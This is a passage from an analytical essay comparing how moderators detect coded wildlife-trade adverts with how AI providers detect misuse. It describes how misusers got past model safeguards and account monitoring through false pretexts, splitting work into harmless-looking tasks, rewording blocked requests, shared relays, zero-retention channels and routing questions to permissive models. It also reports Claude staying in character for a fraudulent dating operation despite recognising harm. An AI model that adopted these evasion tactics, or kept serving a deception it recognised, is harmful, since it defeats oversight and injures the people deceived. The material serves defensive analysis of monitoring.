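4. Rank the words by score. High scorers that aren't on the original list are possible code words, and a moderator can check them.

For example, if BERT gave "ice" probabilities of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05 in three sentences, the word's score would be 0.40. The method requires only the plain terms and enough posts by people who use both plain terms and code words for the same things, so it doesn't need any examples of code words.

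Zhu and colleagues ran it on 1.27 million posts from 46 Reddit forums about drugs and dark-web markets. Five of the top ten candidates, and 36 of the top 100, were on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's slang list. Without the second step, those figures fell to three and 26. The list was incomplete, and when the researchers examined ten of the candidates missing from it, they judged only five to be mistakes. They also built a second tool to identify which drug a code word meant. Its top answer was correct for 20% of code words, compared with 3% by chance.

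Zhu and colleagues expected the method to be moderately hard to evade, because a seller would have to change the whole sentence and not just one word, and buyers might then stop understanding it. They couldn't test this because they didn't know whether anyone in their data was trying to evade detection. On a drug forum "pot" may just be the normal word, and they remark that a person who insisted on "marijuana" might be suspected of working for the police.

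The method's main weakness is that it produces another list of words, which can't be used to determine whether "ice" means methamphetamine or frozen water in a particular sentence. *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* (Song, Jang and colleagues, 2025) compares several approaches on 2,000 sentences, half from Reddit drug forums and half from the forum of Silk Road, a dark-web drug market that the FBI shut down in 2013. The researchers excluded sentences containing the plain drug names they had started from, and two specialists marked which nouns in the rest were drug jargon.

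| Method | Recall, Reddit | Flags that were correct, Reddit | Recall, Silk Road | Flags that were correct, Silk Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list from Zhu and colleagues' method | 26% | 59% | 41% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini with detailed instructions | 79% | 43% | 79% | 39% |
| Song and colleagues' own detector | 62% | 67% | 69% | 58% |

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, found three times as much of the Reddit jargon as the word list did, but more than half of its flags were wrong. Song and colleagues' detector was better at balancing finding jargon with avoiding wrong flags. It learned mainly from sentences in which the target word was hidden, so it relied mostly on context and gave only a little weight to the word itself.

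These conditions were favourable because nearly one noun in ten in the Reddit sentences was jargon. The published figures imply that GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged about 11% of the other nouns. At the same error rates, fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct on a general site where one noun in 1,000 was jargon.

More recent models improve on this approach mainly by needing less preparation. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), named after a coded complaint in a Chinese review, tests whether models can tell that a review contains coded language. The models, which included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, received only a definition and a few examples. Gemini caught the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B had the highest share of correct flags, and DeepSeek had the best balance between catching coded reviews and avoiding false alarms.

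A model that works this way can assess a whole post instead of a single word, including a disguise that appears only once. Zhu and colleagues' method needs many instances of the same context before the probabilities add up. Much stronger models have come out since these tests. Neither test covered wildlife adverts, and in both, catching more cases also meant wrongly accusing more people.

### Pretexts given to AI models

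Code words are less useful to someone misusing an AI model, because a monitoring model of similar ability will usually understand any code word the main model understands. The user can avoid this problem with a pretext, stating the subject openly but lying about the purpose.

The best-known case is an intrusion campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and broke into a few. Its operators said that they worked for legitimate security firms and that Claude was helping with defensive tests. Companies do pay people to break into their networks, so the claim was believable. The operators also split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. By Anthropic's account, the sustained activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026)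 adds that attackers from state services to lone individuals have since adopted the same approach.

Google's threat analysts reported similar cover stories that month. After Gemini refused one user's request, the user tried again, claiming to be in a hacking contest, where participants break into practice systems. Others said they were students working on a university project or a paper.

The weapons cases in Anthropic's 2026 report also involve false purposes. A group in northern Yemen hid that its guidance software was for missiles, and the company's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. A user in China posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector while drafting a proposal that Anthropic believes was meant for the Chinese navy.

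Vague descriptions can serve the same purpose as false ones. One researcher used Claude to redesign toxins on a computer for a national research programme, mostly describing the aims as medical. When using Claude to write quarterly progress reports, the researcher told it to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins deliberately imprecise. It isn't clear whom this was meant to fool, but it may have been the reports' human readers at least as much as Anthropic's software. The classifier let most of the work through by design, because it was meant to keep novices away from known biological weapons, not to stop experts studying new compounds. Anthropic banned the account for using Claude from an unsupported region, and it does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases meant any harm.

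Other users were surprisingly frank with the model. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that wrote social media posts as invented Americans, some of them complaining that data centres were pushing up electricity bills. The operators disguised themselves from readers, but they gave ChatGPT a report setting out their objectives and had it polish other reports about keeping accounts alive on social media. In a second group of accounts, one user called its network a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated posters, and asked for content that would benefit China.

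A Russian procurement manager in Anthropic's report was just as open with Claude. Emails to suppliers concealed who the goods were for, but briefings that Claude helped write for the manager's boss described the scheme as a way around European trade controls. These users told the model what they were doing because it could do the job better with that information. Frank users are the easiest to catch, so they are probably overrepresented in published cases. Anthropic regards openly stated malice as a sign of an unsophisticated user.

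### Understanding a request without knowing its purpose

The second prediction of the model in the previous section was that the need to be understood limits disguise. The evidence on code words mostly supports this. People mostly use a few terms, and they teach them to strangers in public. In AI misuse, the need to be understood limits how far users can disguise the subject of a request, but not its purpose. A better monitor will recognise a request about breaking into a network however the user phrases it. But an honest security tester and a criminal can send the same request with the same explanation, and even a better monitor can't tell them apart from the text alone.

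The odds calculation used for the word "bone" also applies to claims of permission. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of intruders who ask for this kind of help claim to have permission, and so do 50% of honest testers. The claim then multiplies the odds of misuse by only 1.2, compared with four for the netsuke label. Pretexts are also less likely to leak than seller slang, because the person using one never has to share it with anyone. And while a seller's code becomes more revealing as more sellers adopt it, the best pretext is whatever honest users say most often.

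Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from its toxin cases. It argues that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical fields where the same work can be used to heal or harm, so no classifier can block all the harm without also blocking some of the benefit. In its view, the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is to limit them to vetted users.

A pretext at least gives an investigator a story to check. If someone claims to be testing a client's network, the investigator can ask who the client is, and one test wouldn't usually cover about thirty organisations. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military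 institute. Partly because of that mismatch, Anthropic investigated further and found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in regions where the company doesn't offer Claude.

The people behind the platform regained access within days of a ban. When material from the chikungunya project reached Claude again, it described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function, although the original proposal was about gains. That resembles a seller rewording a blocked listing, though Anthropic doesn't say the block caused the change. The developer also had Claude write code that sent sensitive biology questions to more permissive models, and described the job as fixing excessive refusals, which many honest developers also ask for help with.

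## Images and scattered messages: when no single item shows the offence

Some sellers avoid word filters by writing almost nothing, and others spread an offer over several places. For example, a trader might post a photograph of a parrot with the caption "Good morning, friends", put a phone number in the profile, and answer a question about the price with "message me". Many people post each of these things innocently, so a moderator who sees only one has no reason to remove it.

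### Bird traders who don't mention a sale

Researchers writing in The Conversation studied traders in West Africa who sell wild birds online. They found 400 social media posts in which known traders showed or promoted birds. Working with ornithologists and legal analysts, they identified more than 80 species, some of them highly threatened and barred from international commercial trade. In 80% of the posts, no text indicated that a bird was for sale.

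Even a perfect filter for sales language would therefore have caught only about 80 of the 400 posts. A filter that also looked for species names would have caught more, but it would have flagged many birdwatchers' posts too. Administrators of some closed groups had already told members to avoid certain keywords.

This result differs sharply from that of Xu and colleagues, who found text in all but one of 639 wildlife sales posts on Facebook, probably because the two teams searched differently. Xu and colleagues used keyword searches, which are a poor way to find posts without words. The bird researchers started from known sellers, so they could see those posts too. But sellers already known to researchers may not be typical, and the bird study has no earlier figure to show whether these sellers once wrote more. Sellers whose followers already know what they do also have little need to write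 "for sale", even when there is no filter to avoid.

The researchers combined a post's image with profile descriptions, comments and information from outside the platform to work out what the post was for. Public posts attracted buyers, and the traders could settle payment and shipping in private messages. Some of the trade was legal, so the researchers also needed to know the species and the law in the exporting country.

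### What image detectors achieve

Image detectors can pick up some of the information that a listing's text leaves out. The Coalition to End Wildlife Trafficking Online wrote in December 2025 that AI can spot the grain of elephant ivory faster than a shopper can click to buy it. That speed helps on a site with millions of listings, but published tests raise more doubt about accuracy.

Tamosiunas, Mozzon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated identification of ivory carvings using machine learning*, tried to tell ivory from bone, the material that sellers most often name instead. Their software examines a photograph one pixel at a time. It first separates the object from the background, then estimates how likely each remaining pixel is to show ivory or bone. The score for the photograph is an average over those pixels:

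score = average of (probability of ivory − probability of bone) ÷ (probability of ivory + probability of bone)

The score runs from −1 to +1. The software labels scores above 0.3 as ivory, scores below −0.3 as bone, and anything in between as uncertain. The researchers kept 131 of their 541 photographs for testing. The software labelled 59% of the test photographs correctly, 14% incorrectly and 27% as uncertain. Excluding the uncertain results, it was right about four times in five.

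More than half of the test photographs showed ivory, a much higher share than in a marketplace. The published figures imply that a confident "ivory" classification multiplies the odds that an item is ivory by roughly four, about the same as the label "bone" did in the netsuke count described earlier. Two weak clues can still be useful together. A netsuke that a seller labelled as bone or antler had about an 8% chance of being ivory. If the detector worked as well on netsuke photographs, and its mistakes were unrelated to the label, an "ivory" classification would raise that chance to about 27%.

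The software might not work as well on real listings, where the researchers expect poor lighting and deliberate misrepresentation to cause more errors. All the test photographs came from Wikimedia Commons, the media library that supplies Wikipedia. Even with those photographs, the software tended to classify dark objects as ivory and well-lit ones as bone, and bright spots could cause errors even when the grain was visible. It also can't distinguish new ivory from antique. The researchers describe its 81% accuracy as strong compared with an expert working only from photographs, but they haven't yet given an expert the same test. They estimate that a working system would need more than 10,000 images from marketplaces.

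In *Detection of trade in products derived from threatened species using machine learning*, Kulkarni, Wu and Di Minin (2025) used 39,941 images from IFAW staff, showing elephant, pangolin and tiger products and similar-looking objects made of wood, marble or plastic. The best model was right 84% of the time. It was right at least 90% of the time on pangolin and tiger products, but only 71% of the time on elephant products. A shortage of examples doesn't explain the weakness, since elephant products and their lookalikes made up nearly two thirds of the collection. Carved ivory resembles many other materials, whereas a pangolin scale has a distinctive shape. The researchers also found signs that the model sometimes relied on a photograph's background instead of the object.

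They then built the model into a phone app and tried it on 138 more images. It identified 126 correctly, or 91%. But only 21 of the images showed harmless objects, and the app wrongly flagged six of them. The other 117 showed wildlife products. If one in every 1,000 items on a site were a wildlife product, and the app made errors at the same rates there, it would raise about 300 false alarms for every product it found. Twenty-one objects are too few for a reliable estimate, and most things on a marketplace look much less like ivory than these did, so the real number of false alarms should be lower. The example mainly shows that the 91% depends on testing the app mostly on illegal or restricted items.

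| Detector | Test images | Result on test images | Results on live content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamosiunas and colleagues | 131 photographs of ivory and bone | 59% right, 14% wrong, 27% uncertain | None |
| Kulkarni and colleagues, best model | From IFAW's collection | 84% right; 71% for elephant products | None |
| Kulkarni and colleagues, phone app | 138 additional images | 91% right; 6 of 21 harmless objects flagged | None |
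| IFAW and Baidu | 34 species | 86% average accuracy | Contributed to removal of 15,000 posts |

Of these tools, only the Baidu one has results from live use. IFAW launched its current version in November 2024, according to IFAW's *Disrupting Wildlife Cybercrime* (2024). Removals show that the tool found something, but they don't measure how much it missed. The Helsinki researchers plan to try theirs with online platforms but have not yet done so, according to *KI-App erkennt illegale Wildtierprodukte im Netz* (2026), a report on the study's publication in the Swiss magazine Tierwelt. They want the app to flag suspicious items and leave decisions about legality to the authorities.

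An image detector alone can find a parrot but not an offer to sell it. When the same Helsinki group published an earlier detector, it was already developing models that analyse images and text together, according to the University of Helsinki's *New AI methods to tackle the illegal wildlife trade on the Internet*. General-purpose language models that accept images now make this easier. A moderator can give one the photograph, caption, profile and comments and ask whether together they amount to an offer, much as the bird researchers did by hand.

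Running a large model on every advert would be expensive, so a marketplace could have it label a sample and train a smaller classifier on those labels. The smaller classifier would also learn the large model's mistakes, so people would have to check some of the labels, including those on adverts that both models classify as harmless.

### Misuse divided into ordinary requests

People who misuse AI can split their work in a similar way. Anthropic describes a user in Iran who used free accounts spread over 16 one-person organisations to build malware and fake login pages for spying on other Iranians. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Its safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the project into ordinary-looking web development tasks and continued them in later, smaller sessions. The Russian procurement manager from the previous section also needed price requests,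 tender documents and lists of suppliers, which businesses ask for every day.

In these cases, someone who read the whole project could see what it was for. Even a full reading might not have revealed the purpose of a network of dating apps that Anthropic cut off in 2026. A studio in China ran more than 20 apps that it advertised as having only human members, but Claude played the characters behind about three quarters of the profiles. Over two weeks in April, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these characters, which exchanged about 2.4 million messages with at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep talking. The studio also hired real people to make video calls and follow users on social media, which helped convince users that the other profiles were real.

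The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Many people knowingly chat with AI characters, so an affectionate message from one is not evidence of fraud. The advertising and the payments made these messages fraudulent, and neither was visible in any exchange. Models from other companies edited profile pictures and suggested replies for the hired workers, so no single AI provider saw the whole operation.

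A small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled did contain a clue. Claude's reasoning showed that it recognised the harm, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but it stayed in character. Such clues may be too rare to help judge a single conversation, but the operation was so large that a clue in one message in a thousand would have appeared more than 2,000 times in two weeks.

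Work split into pieces is easier to trace in the bird trade than in AI misuse, because bird traders leave the pieces for buyers to put together and investigators can do the same. An AI provider may hold many of the pieces of a split project, but it can use them only if it keeps records and can tell which pieces belong together.

### Adding up evidence across an account

One way to detect divided work is to give each account a running estimate of how likely it is to be misusing the model, and to update that estimate after every exchange. The calculation is the one used earlier for a single flag, repeated:

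odds after monitoring = starting odds × (strength of each clue)^(number of clues)

The strength of a clue is how much more often it appears among offenders than among honest users. Suppose, as an invented example, that the odds of an account being harmful start at 1 in 100,000 and that each exchange is twice as likely to come from an offender as from an honest user. One such exchange is nearly worthless as evidence, but the estimate doubles each time:

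| Suspicious exchanges | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the account is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.002% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 25% |
| 17 | 131,072 | 57% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 91% |

The account looks harmless for most of this time, and then the estimate rises quickly. A provider that reset its estimate after every conversation might never see that rise.

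Suppose the same person spreads the 20 exchanges evenly over ten accounts. Each account has two, so its odds are only 4 in 100,000, and the provider has almost no reason to look at any of them. If the provider could tell that the ten accounts belonged to one person, it could combine the evidence and get back to 91% without improving the classifier.

Honest work on the same account can also hide misuse, because an exchange more typical of honest users than of offenders should lower the odds of misuse. If the 20 suspicious exchanges were mixed with ten ordinary ones, each of which multiplied the odds by 0.8, the chance of misuse would fall from 91% to about 53%. Offenders can easily produce ordinary exchanges, and many do so simply because they have other work. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group in Russia that was building software for attack drones, and the group had used eight of them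 only for ordinary freelance jobs. Adding up the evidence for each project may work better than averaging everything a person does.

### When the clues aren't independent

The 91% figure holds only if each exchange is a separate piece of evidence, and often it isn't. Someone who tests the security of company networks for a living will ask about break-ins repeatedly for the same innocent reason, so exchanges after the first few add little new evidence.

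Monitoring can be limited by honest users whose work looks the same as an offender's. Suppose one honest user in 1,000 has a job that leads to exactly the same suspicious exchanges as an offender's project. Those exchanges can then multiply the odds that a user is an offender by at most about 1,000. If the chance starts at 1 in 100,000, it rises to only about 1%, even after a thousand exchanges. The provider would need another kind of evidence, such as proof of the person's employer or a client's permission for the test.

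The software can also repeat an error. The ivory detector that tends to label dark objects as ivory might mislabel all ten photographs that a dealer in bone carvings took in the same dim room. The ten results would look like strong evidence but would provide little more than a single result. A second, different detector would help only if it didn't make the same error in dim light.

### Anthropic's account risk score

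In practice, companies don't know the exact strength of each clue, and may use a score based partly on judgement instead. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, describe one that Anthropic developed for accounts involved in hacking. The AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, combines a user's activity in Anthropic's chat app, its coding tool and its programming interface. The maximum is 100 points:

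| Part of the score | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the user's intent is, technical skill, intelligence about the user, and attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model can help with the harm, and how easily the product in use can automate it |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or possible consequences, as judged by classifiers and investigators |

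Security analysts often multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the score is zero if any of them is missing. Guru and colleagues add them instead. Their example is an inexperienced user who accidentally produces software that could spread from computer to computer. The user means no harm, so a multiplied score would be zero, but Anthropic would still want to know. With addition, a user who has built working malware also gets a high score even if no one has found a victim yet.

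An ARiES score measures how much attention a case deserves. A score of 91 doesn't mean a 91% chance that someone is an offender. The scored accounts couldn't be used to test that probability, because Anthropic had already banned all 832 of them. The researchers chose accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail, from March 2025 to March 2026. They don't report how honest security testers would score.

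The results do support looking at how a user's actions fit together. The intrusion campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100, yet it used only 30 attack techniques. The median account used 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least 30, and several low-risk ones used more. Across all accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the score (0.27). The campaign stood out because its operators had built a system in which Claude carried out one stage of the attack after another with little human help.

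The techniques most closely tied to high scores were those used inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move from one compromised computer to others averaged 56 points, compared with 47 for the whole group. Some of that difference could come from the scoring itself, because the people and classifiers that assign the points may rate such activity as more serious. Claude also grades the users' technical skill, so a blind spot in the model could affect both its replies and the score. To check part of this problem, the researchers removed the skill grade, and the ranking of the accounts hardly changed.

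Anthropic is using the results to expand its classifiers and is developing signals for patterns such as long chains of automated actions and attack decisions that the AI makes by itself. Looking for these patterns is closer to how investigators recognise a project split across separate requests than counting forbidden requests is. But a company's automated software tests can run for hours without anyone stepping in, so a long chain of automated actions needs other evidence to indicate misuse.

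### The price of remembering

Unlike a marketplace, which can judge a listing and then discard it, an AI provider that adds up evidence over time has to keep some record of each account, including the great majority that have done nothing wrong. It could keep full conversations for a limited time, which would let investigators check a suspicion and reread old messages when they learn of a new tactic. Or it could keep only a running score and delete the text. That would expose less if someone stole the data, but a reviewer couldn't tell whether a high score came from an attack or from a hospital's security test, and a user who appealed would have little evidence to cite.

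Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that it needs both stored data and information about users and their institutions. The provider doesn't keep prompts and outputs for customers with zero data retention, so it mostly can't go back and review their messages together.

A wrong conclusion about an account also does more harm than a wrong refusal. In the invented example, a provider that banned every account at 91% would be wrong about one time in eleven, even if the clues were independent and the starting odds were correct. If it overestimated the starting odds or how independent the clues were, it would ban more honest people, and those whose jobs resemble misuse would be the most likely to lose their accounts.

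Wider searches bring more innocent people under review. Anthropic examined 30 days of biology-related activity it linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Some could have had harmful as well as beneficial uses, but most were ordinary civilian science.

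## Closed groups, private messages and AI use that leaves no record

A common objection to screening is that it drives wildlife sellers into closed groups, private messages and the dark web. The invented seller described earlier moved to a closed group once open listings were likely enough to be detected. Real sellers seem more reluctant to give up public adverts, although the available counts are much more likely to include sellers who stay in public than those who leave.

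### Where monitors find wildlife adverts

*Wildlife Has a Facebook Problem* (Gray and Haysom, 2026) reports on monitoring by GI-TOC and its partners. Between April 2024 and March 2026, teams covering ten countries recorded 21,904 adverts for threatened or protected wildlife on 61 platforms. Facebook had 74% of them and WhatsApp 5%, while no other marketplace or social network had more than 3%. Facebook groups accounted for 76% of the Facebook adverts and more than half of the adverts on all platforms.

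Many of these groups are open to the public. One was called "Pangolins & scales", and when the monitors reported it, Facebook rejected the report. Some people sought as large an audience as possible. A page showing the hunting of protected animals in Laos and Thailand had about 195,000 followers and offered paid subscriptions. The monitors came across 78% of the Facebook adverts without searching for them, either while browsing groups or because Facebook recommended the posts.

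The 76% figure combines open and closed groups, so it doesn't show how much of the trade requires an administrator's approval to see. Facebook is also a poor place to test the effects of strict screening, because sellers there face so little risk that they have little reason to hide. When the campaign group Avaaz searched it for endangered species, it found 129 sales posts in 48 hours using only the search bar. Facebook seemed to have removed 13% of the posts by itself, and a week after Avaaz reported the rest, 43% were gone.

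Sellers also advertise openly outside Facebook's groups. *Crackdowns alone won't stop online wildlife trafficking* (Gibson, 2026) reports that researchers found more than 1,600 primates advertised on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube over six weeks in mid-2025.

### A public advert, then a private deal

Most sellers use open channels first and then private ones. A seller posts a photograph where strangers will see it, and an interested buyer sends a private message. They agree on a price in that conversation, and the buyer pays by bank transfer or through an escrow account, which holds the money until the goods arrive. The seller then sends the animal or product by courier or public bus, or delivers it in person.

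Strangers need a reason to trust each other, so sellers post some of the evidence against themselves. Gray and Haysom found traders who posted screenshots of past payments between their product photographs. Some sellers also photograph an animal beside a piece of paper with the date on it to prove they still have the animal.

Private negotiation is much older than automated screening. Gray and Haysom quote a 1999 article about Singapore that described traders who advertised animals on the internet under false names and left a pager number. A seller who writes "message me" today may be following an old habit. The growth of Facebook groups can also be explained without enforcement. Haysom told Mongabay that the groups replaced many small enthusiast sites because they were free and very good at marketing.

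Sellers need to advertise publicly because they struggle to find new customers through private channels. On Chinese social media, a dealer's posts reach only people who have already become "friends", so TRAFFIC expected dealers to keep advertising on public websites. In 2018 some sellers posted large numbers of rhino horn adverts to lead buyers to social media accounts that offered other wildlife products. Website staff struggled to tell these adverts from adverts for fakes. Removing a public advert can therefore hurt a seller even if every sale takes place in private.

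### What happened when Chinese websites tightened up

China provides a better test than Facebook, because websites there did become stricter and TRAFFIC counted adverts throughout. From January 2012 its staff searched a list of websites every month for ivory, rhino horn and other products, and told the site managers what they found. In June 2012 fifteen large e-commerce companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, pledged not to tolerate illegal wildlife sales. TRAFFIC's 2019 briefing gives the average number of new adverts per month for each year:

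| Year | New adverts per month | Changes in enforcement or in the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2,087 | Companies made their pledge; TRAFFIC went from 15 websites to 24 |
| 2013 | 1,189 | TRAFFIC added search terms |
| 2014 | 1,544 | TRAFFIC began studying social media |
| 2015 | 1,742 | China committed itself to an ivory ban |
| 2016 | 932 | TRAFFIC reached 31 websites and 112 search terms |
| 2017 | 439 | A revised law banned online wildlife adverts from January; the ivory ban took full effect at the end of the year |
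| 2018 | 372 | Police ran a campaign against online sales in April and May |

The number of adverts exceeded 1,500 in most months from October 2014 to November 2015, then fell to around 1,000 a month until the end of 2016. TRAFFIC's wider searches may explain the earlier rise, but narrower searches can't explain the fall, since TRAFFIC was searching at least as widely as before.

Xiao and Wang (2015), in *Moving Targets*, tried to correct for the growing search with an index:

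index = new adverts in a month ÷ (number of products × number of websites)

The index fell by about three quarters, from 45 in March 2012 to 11 in July. But during those months TRAFFIC added nine websites and a sixth product. Multiplying the index back out gives about 3,400 adverts in March and 1,600 in July, a fall of about half. The rest of the drop came from dividing by a larger number, probably because the added websites and product had fewer adverts than the original ones.

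TRAFFIC's 2017 briefing states that the trade then shifted to social media, causing an overall rise in online sales. Its measurements don't establish this, because research on social media began only in March 2014, nearly two years after the companies' pledge, and there is no earlier figure for comparison. In mid-2016, TRAFFIC resurveyed 58 accounts from a year earlier and found that their ivory adverts had fallen from 227 a day to 135.

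Thirty-one of the 58 dealers had gone, 16 after suspensions and 15 because they had left the ivory business. The remaining 27 had increased their combined adverts from 115 a day to 135, which made up for about 18% of the 112 a day that the others had been posting. But these figures cover a fixed list of accounts, so they miss new sellers and the backup accounts that some dealers had set up in case they lost their main ones.

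A second list, also of 58 accounts, supports the same conclusion. Its daily adverts fell by 25% between the second half of 2017 and 2018, from 273 to 204. Website adverts were falling too, so these accounts weren't picking up the business that websites lost. But TRAFFIC also saw more adverts with no text, which a keyword search can't find, so some of the apparent decline may be due to sellers hiding their adverts better.

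### What a comparison without a control group can show

To know whether the crackdown moved ivory sellers to social media, researchers would need an estimate of what those sellers would have done without it. Chinese shopping in general was moving to phones and social apps in those years. Sellers of jade carvings would make a useful control group, because they attract similar collectors but had no ban to escape. The estimate would then be:

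effect of the crackdown = change in ivory adverts − change in jade adverts

Suppose, as an invented example, that website adverts fell by 33% for ivory and 10% for jade. The crackdown would account for about 23 percentage points of the fall in ivory adverts. If social media adverts rose by 40% for both, there would be no sign that the crackdown had pushed ivory sellers onto social media.

TRAFFIC had no such group, and several things changed at once. Police made arrests, and the government promised an ivory ban. One antiques website in Shanghai also carried more than a third of all the adverts from 2012 to 2016, so a decision by that one company could shift the total. The series does show that buyers on these websites would have seen far fewer illegal products by 2018 than in 2012.

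The timing of one episode also suggests that enforcement mattered. Adverts climbed to 794 in April 2018, and TRAFFIC thought that cuts to moderation staff at some companies had probably contributed. In August police called urgent meetings with the companies whose sites were causing the problem, and by October the number had fallen to 108. Shoppers' gradual move to phones can't easily explain such a quick rise and fall. But changes in rhino horn advertising explain part of it, and the number of adverts had already started to drop before August.

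### Why so few sellers use the dark web

A seller who cared most about secrecy could use the dark web, a part of the internet that requires special software and hides its users' identities. Harrison, Roberts and Hernandez-Castro (2016), in *Assessing the extent and nature of wildlife trade on the dark web*, searched 9,852 posts there for 121 terms associated with illegal wildlife, including 30 for ivory. Only four terms produced results, and the only result that was possibly illegal wildlife was the San Pedro cactus, which people take as a hallucinogen.

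A much larger search, reported in *The dark web trades wildlife, but mostly for use as drugs* (Stringham, Maher and colleagues, 2023), had a similar outcome. It covered nearly two million adverts posted on 51 dark-web markets between 2014 and 2020. It found 3,332 for wildlife, or 0.2%, and about 90% of those offered plants, fungi or animals as drugs. There were 22 adverts for elephant tusks and 13 for rhino horn in more than five years. The number of wildlife adverts stayed fairly stable while China banned its ivory trade and technology companies formed the Coalition to End Wildlife Trafficking Online. However, the search terms were in English, so the results don't rule out a move to the dark web by Chinese sellers.

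Gray told Mongabay that Facebook is "like the dark web", since people can post anonymously and outsiders can't search it automatically. But wildlife adverts are much easier for buyers to find on Facebook, which recommends them to people who never looked for them. The dark web has no search engine, so visitors have to know a market's address already. Drug buyers have learned to use dark-web markets, but most ivory collectors have had no reason to.

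The hypothetical seller in the earlier model would earn less on a dark-web market than from an open listing. If the market reached 100 ivory buyers and 1.2% of them bought something, the seller would earn about $60. An open listing was worth $460 to the same seller, even with a 90% chance of detection.

Harrison and colleagues suggest a different reason for the near-absence of wildlife on the dark web: enforcement on the ordinary web may be too weak to push sellers out. A lack of buyers would also explain it, and the two explanations could both be true. Stringham and colleagues think the dark-web trade may still grow if enforcement makes popular sites harder to use.

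### The adverts that monitors can't see

All these counts over-represent places that researchers can enter. Xu and colleagues' 639 Facebook posts came from personal profiles, public groups and community pages, so their method couldn't have found a closed group. GI-TOC's teams kept a platform on their list only if a first scan had found wildlife adverts there. Closed circles also try to keep investigators out. Xiao and Wang describe Chinese dealers who check their followers and block those who never buy anything or who regularly ask questions, as a researcher is likely to do.

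If researchers knew how much they were missing, they could correct for it:

estimated adverts = adverts found ÷ share of adverts that monitors can see

GI-TOC's monitors found about 1,100 adverts on WhatsApp and 16,290 on Facebook, but WhatsApp could still be the larger market. If the monitors could see half of Facebook's adverts but only one in fifty of WhatsApp's, the true totals would be about 33,000 on Facebook and 55,000 on WhatsApp. Those shares are invented for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones. The 74% figure describes where monitors found adverts, which may be quite different from where most trade takes place.

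The same problem makes trends hard to interpret. When a public advert disappears, the count falls whether the seller has quit or moved to a private chat. Open monitoring can show that many sellers still want a public audience, but not how many others have learned to sell without one.

### AI use without a lasting record

AI users can also avoid review, for example through zero data retention, which hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want. The provider can still run a classifier during the conversation and block a harmful answer, but it keeps no messages to review later.

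Another way is to go through an intermediary, which passes on many people's requests through accounts it controls. Anthropic found one relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Unlike the person in the previous section who spread work over several accounts, these customers share an account, and the honest ones make it look safer. If each suspicious exchange doubles the estimated odds of misuse and each ordinary one multiplies them by 0.8, about 62 ordinary exchanges, which a busy relay could supply in minutes, cancel out 20 suspicious ones.

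The life-sciences platform described earlier, which Anthropic discovered in May 2026, sent researchers' requests through computers in the United States to get around the regional block. It also used a zero-data-retention service that hid the content. Its developers did their own work outside that service, through resellers and accounts with made-up identities.

According to the company, the blocked request that led investigators to the platform would normally have gone through the platform. The investigators may therefore have found it because someone sent the request outside the hidden channel.

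Anthropic banned every account it had linked to the operation, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and alerted other AI companies and government authorities. The operator had access again within days. Within weeks the developers were using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the researchers were still reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. Banning the developers' accounts did not close that route, because the researchers were customers of a company that was itself Anthropic's customer. To close it, the partners would have to find out who was behind the requests or give Anthropic enough information to do so.

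### Models that nobody monitors

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model privately, without a provider. No data goes back to the developer, as the technology news site The Decoder notes. Users can also modify the model, and the developer can't add safeguards to copies they already have. Some models need little modification to be misused. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the hacking and sensitive biology tasks it received.

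Some users combine monitored and unmonitored models. A consultant who was probably working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran models on its own computers. Anthropic's ban on the consultant ended Claude's help with the design, but the system could keep running.

The main drawback of an unmonitored model is lower ability, and recent estimates put the gap at a few months. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude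 Opus 4.6, released that February, on a set of 70 hacking and security tasks.

These estimates suggest that screening a closed model often delays access to a dangerous ability instead of preventing it. If the best closed models could first do some harmful task in June, an open-weight model might first do it between October and the following January. That delay can be valuable if defenders use it, for example to fix software flaws before attackers get the same help.

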